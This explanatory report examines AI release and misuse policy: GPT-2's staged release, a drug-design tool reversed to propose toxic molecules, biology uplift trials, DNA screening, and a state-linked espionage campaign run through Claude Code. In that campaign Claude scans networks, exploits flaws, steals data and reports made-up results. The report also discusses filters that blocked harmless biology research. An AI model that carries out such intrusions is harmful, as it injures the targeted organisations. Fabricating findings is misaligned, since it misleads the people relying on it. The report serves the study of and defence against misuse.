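OpenAI's restraint influenced some other developers. Hugging Face decided not to release a large conversational model, Grover's developers initially withheld its largest versions, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. But by August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version more than five times as large.

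Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, suspects that the slow release of GPT-2 provoked copies because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. This is a notable concession, since Clark helped write the 2019 announcement, but nobody can test the claim. Even if immediate publication had led to fewer copies, it would not have reduced access, because everyone would have had the original model.

### When publication helps attackers

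OpenAI called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where people who find a software flaw usually tell the maker first and the public later. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that the comparison with computer security can mislead. They ask whether publishing research helps attackers more than defenders, and leave aside its other benefits, such as scientific progress. Their answer depends on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether each side can use it, and whether a fix exists.

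Publishing research most helps attackers who can use it but couldn't have produced it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A small extremist group that could fine-tune a model but couldn't afford to train one stood to gain much more from GPT-2's release than a state with a disinformation agency, which could have paid for its own equivalent. Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept that another laboratory will soon publish the same thing as a reason to publish. They argue that researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

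Few attackers could have done much with GPT-2's weights in 2019. Clark now thinks that OpenAI imagined attackers as skilled and well funded as itself, whereas large-scale misuse had to wait for tools that anyone could operate. Among defenders, publication helped universities more than companies such as Facebook, whose many AI researchers would probably have worked out the method themselves. In May, OpenAI found a way to help defenders without helping attackers, by publishing large samples of text from all four sizes of the model. Researchers could use these samples to train detectors without having the largest models, but they still needed the weights to study the effects of fine-tuning.

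A software company can often patch a vulnerability within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. Misuse of GPT-2 relied on people's habit of trusting fluent writing, which no company can patch. Warning the public may also make people distrust true reports. Detectors help, but attackers can use them to discard text that would be caught. When Grover's builders did this with their own detector, the remaining articles were harder to detect. OpenAI published its own detector in November while acknowledging that releasing it would help people evade detection.

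Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. By their criteria, GPT-2 favoured attackers, mainly because no good fix existed. Little was at stake, however, because its text was still unreliable and few attackers were equipped to use the model.

### From staged release to structured access

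*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six release options, from withholding a model to publishing everything.

| Option | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read whatever the developer chooses to announce | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | Use successive versions as they appear | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use the model through a website or app | Midjourney |
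| Cloud-based | Connect their own programs to the model, within the provider's limits | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and modify the model, without some components such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Inspect, modify and reproduce everything | BLOOM |

More openness makes independent research easier and spreads power more widely, but it also makes misuse harder to control. Solaiman found that limits on access became more common after GPT-2, especially for large companies' most powerful models. Staged release fits awkwardly on the scale because it describes a schedule rather than a kind of access. Every version of GPT-2 could be downloaded from the day it came out, so OpenAI could delay later versions but had no way to recall one it had already released.

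*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes that developers let people use a model without handing it over. When a developer discloses only part of its work, outsiders learn either too little to use the model at all or enough to use it for anything. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot without the final piece of code that produced its text, because its replies were often offensive, but anyone who found a substitute for that code online had the whole chatbot. GPT-2's smaller versions had a similar fault, since they were worse at harmful tasks only because they were worse at all tasks.

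Structured access works best with a hosted model. One set of controls governs who may use the model and for what. Another prevents users from modifying or copying it, because the first set would not apply to a modified copy. OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was an early example. Customers needed OpenAI's approval. OpenAI allowed some uses, such as picking out keywords, and prohibited others, such as spam. It judged doubtful uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case, and it could change the rules later.

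Critics object that this concentrates power in companies that also have a commercial interest in control. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and that publishing a model lets people use it freely but gives them no say over how others use it. The strength of this reply depends on the institutions that exist to set those rules. Without them, the developer decides who may use the model and which outsiders may examine it.

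### Publicity or rehearsal

Howard reported that academic language researchers mostly reacted badly to the 2019 announcement, thinking that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to attract attention. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first said that such models were not dangerous. When Salesforce published its own model later that year, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that openness was the best protection. Clark summarises one common view of the release as "weird marketing for a trinket", and concedes that OpenAI ran too few experiments to support its warnings, including none on impersonation.

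Others thought caution was justified. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* disputed the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself. Larger models were already public by November, but OpenAI completed its staged release anyway to give future developers "a test case". Howard could not decide, because he expected publication to bring misuse sooner and secrecy to leave people with fewer defences.

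Clark's later assessment supports parts of both views. Every misuse on OpenAI's list occurred, but mostly years later and with much better systems. The most disruptive use, low-grade content mass-produced for money, was not on the list. GPT-2 was close to harmless, so it was a low-risk model for practising staged release but a poor test of whether a developer would halt one.

A staged release does more than delay access if what happens during a stage could change the next decision, or if defenders complete protective work before the next stage. OpenAI said in August 2019 that a partner's finding or a case of misuse might alter its plans, but it did not say what kind of finding or misuse would be enough. It then learned that extremists could fine-tune the model and that its detector for generated text fell short of OpenAI's own standard, but it still released the full model. Defenders had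 no fix to complete during the GPT-2 stages, whereas they had software flaws to patch during the staged releases of 2026.

The work also has to be done before adversaries find a substitute. After the Brown students published their copy, OpenAI's last months of waiting held back very few people. Clark estimates that training GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and would have cost about $250 in 2024, so withholding it could have delayed others by a few years at most. A leak can shorten that delay much more. Solaiman recounts that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers before publishing the weights, and somebody leaked them after 12 days.

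OpenAI picked its own early-access partners, and researchers who depend on a developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, therefore recommends independent audits during a staged release, with a neutral board to decide who gets early access.

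## Drug-discovery software and biological AI models

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases, had used AI for years before anyone there considered how it could be misused. In 2020 it was invited to speak at a Swiss conference about how people could misuse drug-discovery software to make chemical or biological weapons. "The thought had never previously struck us," its researchers wrote afterwards, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

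### The 2022 toxicity exercise

Some drug-discovery software proposes molecules, scores them and searches for higher scores, so reversing one part of the score directs the search toward molecules it would previously have penalized. MegaSyn, a commercial tool, normally lowered a molecule's score for predicted toxicity. Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist at the company behind MegaSyn, and his colleagues changed it to reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours of computing, it proposed about 40,000 molecules, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Some were known chemical weapons. Many others were new, and the software predicted that a large number of these would be more toxic than an existing nerve agent.

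Urbina said the run "wasn't any different from something we had done before". The team wondered whether it had already crossed an ethical line, and stopped without narrowing the list. It published the result in 2022 as a warning, leaving out operational details, and briefed the White House science office.

The exercise is good evidence that a drug-design tool is easy to redirect, but it doesn't show that any particular molecule is as poisonous as the software predicted, because nobody made or tested one. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational drug design, draws the same distinction and argues that the danger lies in the ease of redirection. The six-hour figure also doesn't account for the experience of the people involved, who had built the tool and knew which part to change.

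### From a design to a weapon

In an early reply, *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) agreed that anyone in the field could reverse such a model, but thought it very unlikely that the results would threaten anybody. These models cannot reliably predict whether a chemist could make a molecule in quantity at a reasonable cost. Many promising drugs fail for that reason, and others fail in clinical trials because they do not act in the body as predicted. A weapon also needs suitable physical properties, such as enough stability to survive storage and use, so a weapon-maker may prefer a less toxic substance that is easier to produce and handle. A government willing to break international law already has known agents that are lethal enough.

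Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had repeatedly failed to achieve in practice what seemed possible in theory. Elana Fertig, a computational scientist at Johns Hopkins University, replied that a quick supply of candidates could still speed up a weapons programme.

The two views are compatible, since a faster first step helps only someone who can complete the later ones. As with GPT-2, the software would most help people who could use its output but could not have produced it themselves, in this case skilled chemists without modelling expertise, who are probably few. Von Csefalvay's argument is weakest where it depends on the software of 2022. He concedes that an attacker might value properties other than lethality, and says only that the models of the time did not help with them. Better models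 could change that, though an attacker would still need a laboratory and materials.

### The novice laboratory trial

General-purpose language models raise a different worry, that they might teach practical skills to people who lack them. The best evidence is the randomised trial that CSIS cites, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

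The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial involved a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Staff gave participants goals but no instructions, and assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

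| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P-value is the probability of a gap at least this large in favour of AI if AI made no difference, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. By that standard, the study did not show that AI helped people complete the core tasks. AI may have helped them grow cells, and those who succeeded with AI did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after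 seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completion. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

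Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold a flask and what healthy cells look like. The models did worst at the DNA task, where they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and novices were unlikely to notice the errors.

The trial may overstate what an amateur could do, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks. It may also understate what AI can do now, because most of the models dated from the first half of 2025 and the participants had four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members might welcome a reassuring answer, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

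Models help much more when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a long virology exercise, on which novices with and without AI scored about the same.

### Biological risk thresholds

No trial of this size covers the models of late 2026, so the public relies largely on developers' own assessments. Anthropic's are unusually detailed. Its safety policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

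- **CB-1:** the model can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it to cause a catastrophe.
- **CB-2:** the model can replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic treats its leading models as having reached the CB-1 threshold, though it says it cannot be sure that they have. It has placed all of them below the higher threshold, CB-2. In June 2026 it said this second judgement was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. It also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 and, according to its *System Card* (2026), did the same for Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records in August that the company revised the definition of CB-2, so it may not have applied the same test to each model.

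In the assessment of Mythos 5.1, biologists who tried to develop attack scenarios with the model gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. But the model made some errors of a factor of ten or more, and some of its figures were guesses. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. The novices in the laboratory trial also had difficulty catching errors.

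In another exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate and someone skilled at using language models, but only two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best team of non-specialists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the non-specialists had largely made up for their lack of expertise. The result is uncomfortably close to what CB-2 describes, although the task was defensive, the plans were never carried out and there were only five teams.

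These tests are also imprecise. Of three chemists who assessed Mythos 5.1, two found it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it a score of zero. Anthropic plans to retire an automated test of DNA design because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the design would work in a living cell. In an outside review, MCNAIR pointed out that the decision depended heavily on tests that require many hours of human work, and found that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May.

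Mythos 5.2, released in November, did somewhat better. Graders estimated that reproducing its users' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these figures in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and agrees that the model is below CB-2. But he wants Anthropic to state what result would have put it above the threshold, and he doubts that the method would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. The first complaint is easier to address. A company that decides what counts as too dangerous only after seeing the scores can always point to something the model still does badly, even if it acts in good faith.

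### Leaving sensitive data out of training

A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. A user who gets past the model's refusals can then extract less. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz attributes that model's relative weakness in hacking and biological threats partly to Anthropic's "avoiding relevant training".

A test of practical virology knowledge shows little sign of such a weakness. Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, while on an older version of the test Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and all the scores are far above the human experts' average of 0.22. Gaps in training could still matter more in a long project than in answers to separate questions.

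Excluding hazardous data from training weakens a model for every user. A vaccine researcher gets the same model as a criminal, and the developer cannot unlock knowledge that the model never acquired. In drug discovery, exclusion can defeat the purpose of the tool. MegaSyn had to learn what makes a molecule toxic in order to avoid toxic drugs, and that knowledge made it possible to reverse the tool to design toxic molecules.

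Excluding hazardous data from training should remain more effective after open release than refusals do, because retraining a model to stop refusing does not supply the missing facts. But anyone who has the missing data can train a downloaded model on them, and much of the data may be public. Exclusion therefore mainly delays people who lack the data or the skill to use them.

### Vetted access for researchers

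The 2022 team proposed that developers check users' credentials before giving them access to easily misused models, data or code. It also suggested keeping drug-design software on the developer's servers. A hosted version could offer only molecules with low predicted toxicity and limit how many each customer receives. This would block the reversal because customers could not change the score. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought such regulation premature without evidence that the software made weapons easier to develop. Von Csefalvay objected that it would burden scientists without stopping a determined adversary, who could build an equivalent with only some scientists and a few hundred dollars' worth of computing.

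Anthropic now vets researchers who want fewer restrictions on a general-purpose model. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks hazardous biology, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic has a similar programme for cybersecurity. Vetting, unlike exclusion, lets a vaccine laboratory use capabilities that Fable blocks.

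The less precise the filters are, the more harmless work they block for researchers who have not passed the checks. In August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The size of the cut suggests that the original filters had stopped a lot of harmless work. Fable continued to block dual-use virology and toxicology, so a toxicologist checking a medicine for side effects might still need to apply for access, which may be hard for researchers without an institution behind them.

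Vetted access does not survive open release at all, because nobody has to apply for weights that anyone can download.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier that screens its orders checks who the customer is and compares each sequence with a list of stretches linked to dangerous organisms or toxins. Screening does not depend on which model produced the design, or on whether AI was involved, so it works equally well against users of open-weight models. It offers no protection against the molecules of the 2022 exercise, which a chemist would make without DNA. The team behind that exercise found few if any checks on companies that make chemicals to order.

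Screening in the United States used to be voluntary. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that also works on biological risks, describes the policy's terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA). The policy also covers benchtop machines that make DNA in a laboratory. New machines may run only jobs that an approved screening program has authorised, except for limited offline use under set conditions. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole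 institution.

The largest gap is the exemption for privately funded buyers. A supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening, and the policy acknowledges that responsible suppliers have had to compete with others that skip it. Major American DNA suppliers have endorsed a law that would cover the whole market, and both chambers of Congress have bills to create one. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could also spread abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

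*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) describes other weaknesses that biosecurity experts have found. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is concerned about sequences below the 50-nucleotide limit and about customers who split their orders among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules do not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. NIST must write the standards and test the screening programs, but it is not guaranteed enough money to do so.

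AI could also redesign a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles any on the list that screening software checks. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four screening programs whose makers had updated them to catch such redesigns. Two reliably detected redesigned fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and the other two improved after further upgrades. According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, Google DeepMind has shown that a design tool could put a hidden mark in the proteins it creates without harming their function, which would let DNA suppliers recognise them. But an adversary could choose a tool that adds no mark, so the lack of one would be weak evidence that a protein was not designed by AI.

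Screening burdens most legitimate scientists less than a restricted model does, because their ordinary orders go through and they keep full use of AI. However, Esvelt expects a great deal of extra work for biosafety officers at research institutions. By 2030, Sentinel Bio, another funder of the novice trial, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, while legitimate buyers can still get genetic material cheaply and easily, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). Gronvall supports screening but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, deliberate or not.

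## Spying with a commercial coding assistant

Breaking into computers requires no laboratory, unlike making a biological virus. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found a group of users doing this with Claude Code, which lets programmers direct the company's AI model, Claude, to write and run software. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. China's foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking.

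### What Claude did and what people did

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A person chose each target. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit them. Where it got in, it collected passwords, copied data and sorted it by its likely value to an intelligence service. It worked mostly with open-source tools that professional security testers also use. The operators decided whether to break in, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take.

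Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. If people do 10 to 20% of the work, each of them can cover five to ten times as much. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, gave a roughly similar preliminary estimate in a sworn statement to a U.S. House hearing in December 2025. He said one operator had used Claude to do the work of a ten-person team.

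These figures leave out the preparation. People first had to build the software that gave Claude its tasks, connected it to the tools and kept track of the results. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called this the hardest part of the system.

Claude was also unreliable. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its findings. Most of the attempted intrusions failed, and Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successes. Nobody knows how many of the same 30 organisations a human team would have broken into, so while the campaign is good evidence that Claude saved the group labour, it is only weak evidence that Claude made the group better at breaking in.

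According to Graham, Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. The company runs several automated systems for detecting hacking, including classifiers (models trained to recognise it) and rules that match known malicious patterns. One system raised an alarm, and a person immediately began investigating. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also gave technical traces of the attacks to partners, including other AI developers, and later improved its classifiers.

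This was fast by the standards of espionage, but too slow to protect the organisations that the group had already entered. Closing a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a network, and Anthropic found signs that the group had passed some of its access to other teams.

### The critics and Anthropic's replies

Reports on intrusions usually list indicators of compromise, such as the network addresses and files the intruders used, so that other organisations can search their own systems for them. Anthropic's report listed none. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025), Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, considered this the report's chief omission. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, told his followers that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". heise online's *Autonomous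 AI Cyberattack* reported that another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement "a marketing stunt".

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. That helps the recipients but not a small hospital without such an agreement, and it leaves outsiders unable to check Anthropic's account. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited the company for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated and which the group could have done with standard tools, details that are missing from Anthropic's report.

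The two sides disagree less about novelty than it seems. Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques but applied existing ones at scale. Beaumont is right that defenders already know how to detect each step. But if a shortage of skilled staff used to limit how many organisations a group could attack, a tool that does most of the staff's work adds risk even when none of the steps are new.

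Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things "that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. According to Anthropic's report, the attackers also got made-up results from Claude and failed against most of their targets, which partly answers his objection.

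Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, also questioned why a Chinese state group that could use private models would choose an American service whose owner was likely to notice. She suspected that the group wanted publicity. Anthropic bases its case for Chinese involvement on overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier groups, the choice of targets, and working hours that followed the Chinese office day and a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose. Graham's simpler explanation is that the group chose Claude because it was good at coding and long tasks. If he is right, a sophisticated adversary may risk exposure to use a better commercial product even when it has a substitute.

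### How typical the campaign was

Spying of this kind was unusual in late 2025. A month before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described adversaries who "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and gained no new offensive ability from OpenAI's models. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, are mostly about romance scams, other frauds and covert political influence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, found that adversaries most commonly use language models for research and troubleshooting, as other users do. It also reported a shift towards systems in which AI carries out several stages of an attack.

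Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026) notes that the study included only accounts Anthropic knew enough about to assess thoroughly. The sample therefore probably favours people who used the model heavily. The most dangerous users stood out for how well they coordinated AI systems and tools, and no longer for their technical skill.

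By September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that the 2025 group's methods had spread to every class of adversary the company investigated.

| Users | Reported targets | Main uses of Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Running phishing campaigns, sorting stolen data, and altering malware when security products detected it |
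| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Searching for unknown flaws in security products, and scanning foreign government networks |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal extortion group | Companies including an airline and an energy supplier | Finding and copying customer data after a break-in |
| One French-speaking activist | 42 political organisations, media outlets and their suppliers; internal access to at least 14 | Writing an exploit, and building a searchable database of people linked to a political movement |

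Anthropic warns that it picked these cases because they were notable, and that most misuse is not like them. None involved its strongest models, Mythos and Fable. Still, the activist's case is striking compared with 2025, because one person without state backing got into at least 14 organisations. Klein's hardest step had also become much easier, because anyone could download software that does much of the same coordination.

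Anthropic says the operators gained speed and scale. Some break-ins took two or three hours, and single operators handled dozens of victims at once. It also says that no operation depended on an entirely new technique. But the Chinese-speaking group found previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and the activist exploited an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program that runs many websites. Defenders could not have patched these flaws in advance.

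Google found criminals preparing to use a zero-day exploit that it believes they developed with AI, the first such case it had seen. The exploit let someone who already had a valid password skip the second login check in a popular administration program. The flaw was a mistaken assumption about whom to trust. Language models are better at noticing this kind of mistake than traditional automated tools, which look for crashes and known kinds of coding error. Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the exploit's code, including a severity score that the model had apparently invented. Google told the program's maker about the flaw and may have stopped the attack before it began.

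All three companies mainly see what happens on their own services, and they decide what to publish. Their reports show what some adversaries can do with AI, but not what share of all attacks involves it.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance after working inside its systems for months, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026). The FBI blamed North Korea. This attack also involved an AI tool, in this case one belonging to Binance.

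The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* reports that the hackers compromised two engineers' computers with a bogus job interview and software hidden in an advertisement. On 20 October they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' machines. Nine days later they drained the money through an engineer's computer. Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, told the newspaper that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The other steps relied on a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused passwords and an overly broad permission, and he said none of them required a model.

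Segal's reading is sound, but the hackers may still have used a model for a step that doesn't require one. Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. Inventing a convincing employer is that kind of work, but nobody has shown publicly that the hackers used AI in the Binance theft.

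The case adds a way to divert commercial AI that requires no account with an AI company. If an outside developer supplied the model behind Binance's tool, that developer would have seen requests from a legitimate customer. The useful precautions were Binance's own, such as limiting what the tool and each engineer could access. Segal also advises engineers to run unfamiliar code only on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards. This costs almost nothing and would have helped whether or not the hackers had AI.

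### What a hosting company can see

An honest security tester and a spy may send a model the same request to look for weaknesses in a particular server. The tester has the server owner's permission, but the AI company never sees the contract that grants it. This limits every safeguard that the company can apply because it hosts the model.

Identity checks can establish who opened an account and who pays for it, but not what the person intends. One of the Chinese-speaking students had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job at another, so a check might have found nothing odd about his interest in hacking. Google also found groups that automated account registration, including confirmation by text message, and pooled many accounts behind one connection. Identity checks don't stop people who use stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model and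 bill the customer for it. The activist worked for a month on stolen keys, and the traffic appeared to Anthropic to come from the keys' owners. Identity checks are most useful against an opportunistic adversary who has neither the software to register false accounts nor the means to steal a key. They also delay honest customers and take away some of their privacy.

A company can instead monitor how customers behave. A single request reveals little, but the 2025 group used many accounts, and a company that compares accounts can notice shared infrastructure or a long list of unrelated targets, though a busy testing firm also has many unrelated clients. The evidence becomes clearer late in an attack, when the intruder is already inside, because a tester rarely needs to copy an entire customer database and rank its contents for intelligence value. A company that acts on weaker signs will catch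 more attacks early but also interrupt more legitimate work, like that of Hugging Face's responders. Some customers will also refuse to have their activity inspected.

Bans take effect immediately and do little harm to honest users when the company has identified the right account. They delay an adversary only until it gets another account, which may take minutes for a group with a stock of them. If the adversary was using a stolen key, cancelling the key also cuts off the customer who owns it until that customer installs a new one.

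Sharing information can fill some of the gaps in what each company sees. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that adversaries may use different models at different points in an operation, so each developer may see only a harmless-looking part. If one developer shares the addresses and patterns it has found, others can search for them. Anthropic's September 2026 report published indicators for several of its cases, which partly answers the complaint about the first one. But indicators go out of date when an adversary changes its addresses, and the Russian group had automated the process of altering malware that security products recognised.

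Graham told Congress that Anthropic could detect and disrupt the 2025 campaign because the group had to use Anthropic's systems. Had the group run an open-weight model on its own computers, no AI company would have received an alert, and only the 30 targets would have been in a position to notice.

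## Claude Mythos and release to defenders first

In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic could close the spies' Claude accounts only after it noticed them. In April 2026 it tried restricting access beforehand. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company would not sell its new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. In this defender-first release, it gave the model to organisations that make or protect widely used software, so that they could repair their systems before adversaries had anything similar.

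### What Mythos Preview could do

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's method of searching for flaws as simple. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked the model to find a vulnerability and left it to experiment. Each copy of the model started from a different file so that they would not all find the same flaw. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

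The oldest flaw they describe had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When another computer reported which pieces of a message had arrived, OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range was plausible but did not check the start. An attacker could crash the machine remotely by sending an absurd starting number that made a later calculation overflow. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

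The larger change was in building exploits. Anthropic tested its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had already patched. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic also ran both models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each could cause on a scale of one to five, where five meant complete control of the program.

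The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the UK government's own tests. One used a cyber range, a simulated computer network, where taking over a company required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source programs completely taken over | 0 | 10 |
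| Average steps completed on the 32-step range | 16 | 22 |
| Full takeovers of the range in 10 attempts | 0 | 3 |

No defenders monitored the range, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a foothold, but that it was not yet known whether it could attack well-defended ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, checked Anthropic's claims against about fifteen security benchmarks and called the model a major advance in exploit development.

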